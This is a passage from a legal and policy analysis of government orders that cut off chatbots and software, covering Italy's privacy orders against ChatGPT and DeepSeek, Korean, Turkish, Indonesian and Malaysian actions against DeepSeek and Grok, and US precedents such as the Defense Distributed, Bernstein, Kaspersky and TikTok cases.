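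Of that sum, €9 million was for failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the breach to the Italian authority. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to carry out the information campaign properly. This last part is the most relevant here because OpenAI was being fined for disobeying an order that the authority had made a condition of restoring the service. The authority passed the complaint about accuracy to its Irish counterpart.

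OpenAI appealed the fine, which Chiara (2025) discusses in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. In March 2025 a judge suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the data protection authority's whole decision.

Judge Damiana Colla decided the case on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU establishment in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator, even over cross-border complaints. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. Colla ruled that because the Italian case was still open when Ireland took over,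 the authority should have passed it to the Irish regulator, as regulators in other countries had done with theirs.

Colla never considered whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted once the full reasons were available. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before then, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, a description the judgment does not support. The same article argued that the findings against OpenAI were hard to contest on the merits. It is unclear whether the authority has appealed further.

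OpenAI did not challenge the 2023 order in that case. It could have taken the order to court within 60 days, but instead it asked the authority to lift the order and met the conditions. So no judge has ruled on whether a regulator may in effect switch off a chatbot this way. The annulment also doesn't imply that the order was unlawful, because in March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised EU base and no single regulator was in charge of overseeing it.

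The same authority later acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the ruling makes it harder to repeat the 2023 order against OpenAI, since Ireland's regulator would normally take the lead. Colla mentioned an exception that lets other national regulators adopt urgent provisional measures, so a repeat is still possible.

### What the outage did

Economists quickly saw the ban as a natural experiment. ChatGPT became unavailable throughout Italy on a date that users had not chosen, while it stayed available in neighbouring countries. Researchers could therefore estimate the ban's effect by measuring how behaviour changed in Italy and subtracting the change in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

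#### Programmers

In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky followed 8,193 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4%. Their headline finding that output fell by around 50% is based on this drop. The finding is fragile because their broader measures of coding activity showed no significant fall, users without an affiliation showed no effect, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

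Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue", a reported bug or request. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, but they admit that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

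Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result by studying a longer period. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews and discussions rose by 9.6%. In their data, beginners' output benefited most from access to ChatGPT.

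The longer window makes this the better estimate of the effect of a month without ChatGPT, because software projects take weeks and a four-day window mostly captures the initial disruption. But it also leaves more time for other differences between the countries to affect the figures. The contradictory results for beginners remain unexplained, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

All three papers probably understate how much losing ChatGPT hurt the people who depended on it. They average over every programmer in the sample, including those who had never used ChatGPT, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. None of the papers separates GPT-4 subscribers from users of the free version, so they can't isolate the effect of losing the frontier model.

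#### Ways round the block

Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated what would have happened without the ban by building a statistical stand-in for Italy from other EU countries. On the first working day, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than in the stand-in, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises a user's location, rose by roughly 9%.

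People who searched for a VPN didn't necessarily use one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Still, a determined subscriber in Italy could regain access to GPT-4 in an afternoon with a VPN, which wouldn't have worked for Fable 5 because it was off everywhere.

#### Share prices

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied investors by comparing Italian companies with matched companies elsewhere in Europe. WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy* also describes this comparison. Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a share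 is worth.

An 8.7% loss looks far too large to be the effect of one month without ChatGPT. Even a company that earned nothing for a month would lose only a twelfth of a year's profit, and a share price normally reflects many years of profits. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that Italy would restrict AI more widely, or something else may have hurt those companies that month. In either case, the figure is poor evidence of what ChatGPT was contributing to Italian business at the time.

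The researchers' findings about financial analysts are easier to believe. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian company, a comparison that rules out most other explanations. In a later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used tools that detect AI-written text and found that the Italian analysts' use of AI had also fallen.

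### Data or model?

The case for calling Italy a precedent rests on what happened to users. A public authority issued a binding order, and people who were paying for the best model on the market lost access to it. The order was about data, but that made little difference to subscribers. Like Anthropic in 2026, OpenAI did more than the order's wording required because it had no quicker way to comply.

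The case against treating the order as a precedent is that the authority was enforcing general privacy rules, which would apply equally to a supermarket's loyalty card. It made no finding about GPT-4's abilities and never suggested that the model was too dangerous to offer. The EU's AI Act was not yet law at the time.

One of the four complaints was close to an objection to the model itself. If OpenAI had no right to train on Italians' personal data, then GPT-4 was arguably the product of an unlawful act, and any use of it would be tainted. An authority could have demanded retraining or deletion on that basis. The Italian board instead asked for a different legal justification and an opt-out form, then let the same models return, which is good evidence that its target was OpenAI's conduct.

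Judged against the five conditions, the order was clearly official and binding. It threatened criminal penalties from the start, and the later annulment of the fine does not change that. Italians had already had access to ChatGPT for four months and to GPT-4 for about two weeks. The order also caused them to lose that access. OpenAI had shown no sign of wanting to leave Italy, and the Garante wrote that the violations had stopped because of its emergency intervention.

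GPT-4 meets the frontier condition, and its subscribers are enough even though most Italian users probably had only GPT-3.5.

The order fails the condition about the target because it was aimed at the use of data through one app. It meets the other four conditions, though it applied in only one country. Someone who judges orders purely by their effects could reasonably drop the failed condition and call this the first government withdrawal of a frontier model. But the order is little help as a precedent for a government worried about what a model can do. If OpenAI's privacy practices had complied with the GDPR in March 2023, the Italian authority would have had no grounds under that law for stopping GPT-4, however dangerous it believed the model to be.

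## Country blocks on DeepSeek and Grok

In January 2025 the Garante again used its GDPR powers, against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot had just reached the top of the download charts. OpenAI had responded to the 2023 order by blocking all users in Italy, but DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, and people in Italy could still use the chatbot on its website that December.

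Over the following year, officials elsewhere tried to restrict either DeepSeek or Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. Their results varied widely, largely because some needed the company's cooperation while others could work through internet providers instead.

### Four ways to cut off a chatbot

The mildest measure is to remove the app from a country's app store. Apple and Google run a separate store for each country, and removal stops new downloads there. The app still works on phones that already have it, because it only passes messages to and from the developer's servers, and the website still works too. The stores also go by the country set in a user's account, and Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* noted that people whose accounts were set to another country could still download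 the app.

A government can also tell internet providers to block the service's domain, its address on the web. When someone opens a website, their device looks up the site's numeric address on a directory server, usually one that their internet provider runs. The provider can block the site by making its directory return nothing or by discarding traffic to the numeric address. The app normally stops working too if the provider blocks the addresses it uses. This method doesn't require the developer's help, which makes it attractive against a foreign company. Users can get round the block with a VPN, or sometimes by switching to another directory server.

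Alternatively, the developer can refuse connections from one country, as OpenAI did with Italy. This blocks both the app and the website for existing and new users, but a VPN can get around it too. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* cited VPNs as a main reason software is hard to ban.

All three methods leave the model running in the rest of the world. To stop it everywhere, the company has to shut it down on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and that works only if nobody else has the weights.

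### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante sent DeepSeek questions about its use of personal data on 28 January 2025. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. Stanzione, the authority's president, told ANSA (2025), the Italian news agency, that he didn't know whether the disappearance "was down to us or not".

DeepSeek replied that it had removed the app from Italian app stores itself, that it had never entered the Italian market or planned to, and that the GDPR did not cover its activities. The authority found that the website still worked in Italy, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of cyberattacks. The authority rejected DeepSeek's argument because the GDPR applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

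On 30 January the board ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) relies on the same article of the GDPR as the ChatGPT order, and breaching it carries the same kinds of criminal penalty and fine. The board found that DeepSeek had not answered its main questions, had published its privacy policy only in English, and had not explained its legal basis for each use of data. It also objected that DeepSeek kept the data in China without the required safeguards and had appointed no representative in the EU. The board called the limit on processing "definitive", set no end date and opened an investigation.

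The authority announced the order in a press release, Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and claimed in the headline that it "blocks DeepSeek". However, according to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, people who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use the website. The authority wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation, but it could not demand a block. Italian law lets officials order providers to block sites for copyright infringement or illegal betting, but at that time it did not let them do so for privacy violations. The providers said they were open to dialogue but did not block DeepSeek.

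The best evidence that the order failed is that another Italian regulator could still use DeepSeek. In April 2025 the competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its models make things up. The authority's decision, AGCM (2025), records that on 10 December officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into DeepSeek and got a reply in Italian. They cited this exchange to show that the chatbot was not a search engine.

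The competition authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised to add warnings in Italian and to show its terms in Italian whenever it detected an Italian internet address. The warnings were in place by 30 April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). One Italian authority had therefore helped to improve a service that another had told DeepSeek to stop providing to Italians, at least in any form that used their personal data. The promise also undercuts any claim that DeepSeek was unable to comply with the order to stop, because it could use the same address check to block Italian connections.

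### South Korea's suspension of downloads

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission because the commission asked for less. The commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. The company appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission then recommended suspending the service while DeepSeek fixed the problems. DeepSeek accepted, and new downloads stopped at 6 pm on 15 February.

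Two days later, officials said DeepSeek had collected too much personal information, had not told users properly about sharing it with other companies, and had sent some of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The website and installed apps kept working. Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025) reported that the commission could only advise existing users not to type personal information into the chatbot.

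Nam Seok, the official in charge of the investigation, said that DeepSeek could take no appropriate measures for people who already had the app, and that blocking was "not easy" because of the nature of the internet. This is hard to accept, since OpenAI had refused connections from a whole country two years earlier. The commission gave Korea Daily a better reason, that a full ban could be controversial before it had established whether DeepSeek was liable.

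On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data without consent to three companies in China and one in the United States. One of the Chinese companies, a ByteDance affiliate called Volcano, had also received the text of users' prompts. The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The same report puts daily use at about 50,000 people over one month. The 1.5 million figure looks like 50,000 multiplied by 30, which would count a regular user many times.

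DeepSeek returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, as Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported. By then it had published a privacy policy in Korean, with a section on Korean law, and had let users refuse to have their data transferred abroad or their prompts used for training. The commission had also told it to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano. An official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* said the commission had not yet been able to verify the deletion.

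The suspension was not backed by a legal penalty. The commission's April recommendations could be, because under Korean law they would count as an official correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. But they covered how DeepSeek should run the service after it returned, and did not require it to withdraw anything.

Many governments restricted DeepSeek only on their own equipment. Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned it from government devices, and South Korean ministries and police blocked it on their computers. These bans aren't withdrawals, because the governments were acting as employers. Their staff and everyone else can still use the app on their own phones.

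### Why nobody could recall R1

DeepSeek's best model, R1, would have stayed available in Italy even if the company had fully obeyed the Garante, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* described R1 and its code as free for anyone to use and modify.

Suppose a hospital in Milan downloaded R1's weights on 25 January 2025. The weights are very large files, which the hospital loads onto its own computers and runs with separate software. Staff can then send questions to the model without connecting to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek deleted its own copy of R1 and went out of business, the hospital's copy would still work as before.

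The order did not apply to the hospital, because the Garante addressed it to two DeepSeek companies and limited it to data they processed in running the DeepSeek service. The hospital would have its own duties under the GDPR, as it does for patient records in any other software. To remove R1 from Italy, a government would have had to ban holding or running the model's files, get websites to stop offering them, and trace every existing copy, including renamed or modified ones.

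Most people don't run large models themselves, and the full R1 is far too big for an ordinary laptop. Closing the official service would therefore have cut off many users, at least until they found another company that hosted the model. But the people most determined to keep a model are also the most likely to have saved a copy.

This hardly mattered to the Garante, because it was most worried about data going to China, and the hospital's prompts never go there if it runs a local copy. It would matter to a government that feared what a model could do, since someone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, and no company is monitoring the conversation. The privacy orders against DeepSeek are therefore of little help in working out how a government could deal with a dangerous model whose weights are public.

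### Turkish orders against Grok's posts

Grok has its own app, but X users can also mention it in a post and get a public reply. In July 2025 a temporary change to its filters removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics, and Grok began producing vulgar replies about Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation under laws that make such insults a crime. On 9 July a court ordered 50 of Grok's posts blocked to protect national security and public order. X deleted some of them and hid the others from users in Turkey. The transport minister said the same day that Turkey had not banned Grok as a whole but would do so if necessary, according to the Reuters report *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (The Star, 2025). Bianet's later article *Turkish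 court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* mentions a broader ban order that came from the same investigation but was never carried out.

In September 2025 a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A of the country's internet law. X had not enforced the order when the Stockholm Center for Freedom reviewed the cases in 2026 in *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Enforcement would have stopped people from bringing Grok into public conversations, but according to Bianet it would not have affected the chatbot built into X.

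Turkish courts were still blocking individual Grok posts in August 2026, when they ordered the removal of two about an alleged fake diploma. Earlier orders covered posts about favouritism in public hiring and stock market manipulation. These orders apply only to what Grok has already written. Someone who asks it the same question may get the same allegation in slightly different words, and the court would have to issue another order. Faruk Çayır, a Turkish lawyer, warned that officials might next try to stop AI systems from answering questions on certain subjects. That would be much closer to an order against a model, though the model would remain available for other subjects.

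### The blocks of January 2026

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block it, Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards against images that would break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting such images after the event. The regulator said in a statement that this failed to address risks in "the design and operation of the AI tool" (The Star, *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content*, 2026). On 11 January it restricted access to Grok until X put effective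 safeguards in place. Internet providers carried out the block on the MCMC's instructions, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*.

Indonesia had acted a day earlier, on 10 January, when its communications ministry blocked the Grok app under a 2020 regulation on private online services. Article 9 of the regulation requires providers to ensure that their systems do not contain or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. The minister, Meutya Hafid, said in a statement reproduced by Perpustakaan DPR, the library of Indonesia's parliament, that the aim was to protect women, children and the wider public from fake pornography. The Philippines also blocked Grok that month.

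*Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (2026), a Reuters story republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called Indonesia the first country to deny access to Grok. Six months earlier, the Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz had called Turkey the first to censor it. Both can be right, since Turkey had removed some of Grok's answers, while Indonesia blocked access to the chatbot itself.

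Grok is hard to block completely because it is also part of X. An internet provider can block Grok's own website and app, but traffic to X is encrypted, so the provider can't easily pick out the Grok traffic. To block Grok on X, it would need X's help or permission to block the whole social network.

xAI had made its first change on 8 January, before any of these blocks, by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not stop Grok from producing them. After several countries had acted, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, according to a statement republished by LexisNexis. A company that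 runs its own model can thus switch off one ability in one country, which is a much finer adjustment than anything an internet provider can make.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. The regulator said X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Sun Malaysia noted that the regulator did not specify the safeguards. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether X had agreed to do more for Malaysia than it had already announced for everyone.

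Indonesia restored access to Grok about a week later, "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to the statement quoted in Reuters' *Indonesia lets Elon Musk’s Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had promised in writing to improve the service and prevent abuse. A ministry official said in Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) that the government would base continued checks on this promise.

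The European Union left Grok online, but the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### How close each model was to the frontier

R1 was at or very near the frontier in early 2025. AFP reported, in a story published by Fortune, that it matched its Western competitors at a fraction of the cost, and ANSA reported that news of its possible advantage over American rivals had sent US technology shares tumbling. These are journalists' summaries, not test results, but the condition only requires a model to be near the top. The same AFP story said that Italy was investigating "DeepSeek's R1 model", but the Garante's order concerns the DeepSeek service as a whole and does not single out R1.

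Grok is harder to judge. The language model behind it was probably close to the frontier in both July 2025 and January 2026, since xAI was competing with the leading American companies. But the January complaints were about pictures made with Grok's image editor, which is not a general-purpose model, and governments would have had the same complaints about a much weaker editor. Users in Indonesia and Malaysia lost access to a capable language model because it was in the same app.

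### Applying the test to these cases

| Action | Official and binding? | Aimed at a model? | At the frontier? | Already in use? | Did access end because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, DeepSeek | Yes | No, at the use of data in one service | Yes, or very near | Yes | No |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | No, a recommendation | No, at one service | Yes, or very near | Yes | Only for new downloads |
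| Turkey, Grok | Yes | No, at posts and one X account | Probably near | Yes | Only to particular posts |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok | Yes | No, at an app because of its images | Probably near for text | Yes | Yes, for between 12 days and three weeks |

The Italian order against DeepSeek is a weaker precedent than the one against ChatGPT, even though the legal power was the same and R1's open weights made it a more interesting case. DeepSeek's app had already gone from the app stores when the Garante's board voted, and its website stayed online afterwards. One could argue that the Garante's questions of 28 January led DeepSeek to withdraw the app, in which case a request for information achieved more than the binding order that followed it.

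Indonesia and Malaysia came closest to what Commerce did with Anthropic in June 2026. Both governments objected to what an AI system could produce, cut off public access, and restored it after the company promised better safeguards. Commerce followed roughly the same course. The Italian and Korean privacy regulators, by contrast, were mainly concerned with where people's data went.

The two blocks still don't meet the condition about the target, because both governments acted against the Grok app and did not try to stop xAI from running the underlying model. Someone who thinks an app and its model are the same thing for ordinary users could reasonably count the blocks as precedents, each limited to one country. That reader would have to accept that the governments withdrew a near-frontier language model more or less by accident, because of a fault in its image tools.

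## Earlier US orders against software, files and algorithms

US agencies had forced technology off the market before June 2026, though never a frontier model. These cases matter because the actions of foreign privacy regulators and communications ministries can't settle what a US official may do under US law. The case closest in form to the Commerce letter dates from 2013 and concerned design files for a plastic gun.

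### The 2013 letter about printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group that designs firearms for people to make at home, began posting its designs online in late 2012 as free files for 3D printers. One set of files produced the Liberator, a working single-shot pistol. People downloaded those files hundreds of thousands of times.

On 8 May 2013 the State Department office that licenses arms exports wrote to Defense Distributed. According to the main appeals ruling in the dispute, the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the department said the files seemed to contain technical data about weapons on the US Munitions List, and that nobody may export such data without approval. It counted posting the files on a public website as an export because foreigners could download them. Breaking the rules could bring a fine of more than $1 million and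 up to 20 years in prison. The group took the files down.

Americans were entitled to have the files. The court noted that publishing them only to US citizens would unquestionably have been legal, and the Department of Justice acknowledged in a court filing that export law did not let the State Department ban making or owning printed guns in the United States. But an open download page had no way to exclude foreigners, so everyone lost access. Anthropic faced much the same problem with Fable 5 in 2026.

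Judges disagreed about whether the letter was an order. The Fifth Circuit majority wrote that the State Department had requested removal. In dissent, Judge Edith Jones quoted the letter's instruction that the group must "remove" the material "from public access" while it sought approval, and concluded that the group had "no practical choice". Jones has the better argument, since the letter cited a law with criminal penalties and made removal a requirement. The letter was still more tentative than Lutnick's, because it said only that the group "may have" broken the rules, whereas Lutnick imposed a new licence requirement outright.

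The letter stopped downloads only from the official source. Other people had already copied the files to sites such as The Pirate Bay, where they remained available. Copies of DeepSeek's R1 would likewise survive an order against DeepSeek.

The department had told Defense Distributed to ask for a formal ruling on whether the files were controlled. The department's rules let an applicant ask for faster handling after 45 days, but the ruling took nearly two years. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Defense Distributed in court, pointed out that officials acted only after the publisher sued. The officials then decided that most of the files needed a licence.

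### The lawsuit and the settlement

Defense Distributed asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would let it publish while the case continued. A Texas judge refused in 2015, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one in September 2016.

The majority compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If the court wrongly refused the injunction, the group would temporarily lose its constitutional rights. If it wrongly granted one, the group would post new files, people would copy them, and no later ruling could get them back. The majority thought that permanent harm to national security outweighed temporary harm to speech. It declined to decide whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export.

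Jones objected that in nearly forty years the State Department had never enforced these controls against files posted online. The full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and a dissenting opinion criticised the panel for relying on "a mere assertion of a national security interest". The Supreme Court also declined to take the case.

The majority's argument would suit an order against a model with downloadable weights, because a mistaken injunction would let copies spread permanently. It fits Fable 5 less well because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled, so a judge could have restored access for a month and then ended it again. An attacker who used the model during that month might still have caused some permanent harm.

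In April 2018 the government was still telling the Texas court that the files could help terrorists, but later that month it agreed in principle to let the group publish them. The Western District of Washington's *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018) describes the deal, which the parties signed on 29 June. The State Department promised to approve the files for unlimited distribution and take them off the Munitions List. Judge Robert Lasnik found nothing in the agreement to explain the government's "dramatic change of position".

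Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the release. Judge Lasnik blocked it on 31 July, the day before Defense Distributed planned to make the files downloadable again. The files had been off the group's site for five years because of a letter. A later ruling set aside the government's decision to allow the release as "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, because the government had not given reasons for reversing its position.

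The government tried again in January 2020 by moving the files from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and another judge in Washington state blocked the State Department's part of the change. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), again by two votes to one.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on judicial review may matter more to AI companies than what it wrote about guns. People normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are unreasoned or beyond the agency's powers. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from that law. The court held that the exemption made such decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable", because nobody can sue the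 government without its consent.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic is based, but not in the District of Columbia, where Legion LegalTech sued over Fable 5. The states had used the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a general rule, so a company that claims its constitutional rights were violated could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its case.

*The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, points out that Commerce's export rules normally exempt anything "published". The department therefore wrote a special provision for gun files. People need a licence before they post a file that can produce a gun's frame or receiver with little or no further work, as the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) explains.

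### Bernstein and code as speech

The Fifth Circuit avoided the question of whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein had raised it in the 1990s with Snuffle, a program he wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Snuffle encrypts messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Bernstein wanted to publish it and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. Officials answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the program, his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in plain English.

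Bernstein sued, and Commerce took over the encryption rules during the case. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for him. The majority relied on the doctrine of prior restraint, under which courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks.

The majority first had to decide whether a program can count as expression. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a computer translates it into machine instructions called object code. Cryptographers had testified that they used source code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as economists use graphs. The government replied that code also makes a computer do things, but the judges answered that expression doesn't lose its protection merely because it has a function.

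They then tested the licensing rules against three safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of censors. A restraint must last only for a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review it quickly. And the censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified. The rules failed because they set no deadline for the president, to whom Commerce had to refer any application it did not resolve within 90 days, and because they barred judicial review of the final decision.

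*Bernstein* has less authority than its frequent citation for the principle that code is speech suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot. The judges had ruled only on encryption source code and expressed no view on object code. Bernstein was also asking to publish something new, so the case did not involve withdrawing anything already published.

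Other appeals courts soon took up the question. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit decided that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it left a lower court to decide whether the encryption rules could stand. In 2001, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program made a computer do.

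The issue came up again in Defense Distributed's dispute with New Jersey. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened legal action if the group kept offering its files to people there, and the legislature then made it a crime to distribute them to unlicensed residents. The group now screens visitors to exclude unlicensed people in New Jersey and anyone outside the United States. A publisher with time to prepare can therefore screen its users to some extent, at least by location.

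In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's claim that all code is protected speech. The judges held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or means to use for expression. Anyone claiming protection must show an expressive use. The group lost because it had treated everything from plain text to printable designs alike without explaining how people used them.

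Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless described the decision as improving technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code. Defense Distributed (2026) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), and the petition is still pending.

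A model's weights would be hard to defend as speech under the Third Circuit's approach, because hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a developer could cite that research as evidence of expressive use. Fable 5's users received text, which looks much more like speech, though it is unsettled whose speech it would be.

### The ban on Kaspersky software

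Commerce had a stronger legal basis when it banned antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company, in June 2024. The department acted under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains. That order rests on the president's emergency economic powers and covers technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) notes that this was the first ban under the order.

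The department gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the country's security services when they ask, which the company did not dispute. Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer. Officials concluded that Russia could use that access to copy files or install malicious code, or could have Kaspersky withhold updates to leave chosen customers vulnerable. They did not need to show that Kaspersky had done any of this.

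The procedure was slow. The Justice Department asked Commerce to look into Kaspersky in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents in May 2022, met the company twice that year and sent it a preliminary decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. Officials rejected them because staff in Russia would still have had access. Anthropic, by contrast, received a demand and a binding letter on the same afternoon.

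Commerce also phased in the ban:

- From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for the banned products.
- From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its threat-reporting network on their machines. Resale and use inside other companies' products became illegal on the same day.

Customers therefore had just over three months to find a replacement. The ban did not require them to delete the software, but antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats. A downloaded AI model doesn't depend on updates in the same way, so cutting them off would be a poor way to withdraw it.

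Kaspersky announced that it would wind down its American business, apparently without challenging the ban in court. The ban is a clear example of a US agency withdrawing a widely used software product by name, but no judge has ruled on it. Commerce could not have used the same power against Anthropic, because Anthropic is an American company. A Chinese model such as R1 would be a more natural target, at least where an American business was using a service run by DeepSeek.

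### The TikTok law

The case of TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, shows how much difference a specific statute can make. President Trump first tried to ban the app in 2020 using emergency economic powers. Federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because the emergency-powers statute does not let a president regulate personal communications or "informational materials". President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, along with similar ones against the messaging app WeChat, according to Crowell & Moring's *Information and Communications Technology and Services*.

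Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies could face penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user if they kept distributing or supporting the app. The law did not punish people for using the app.

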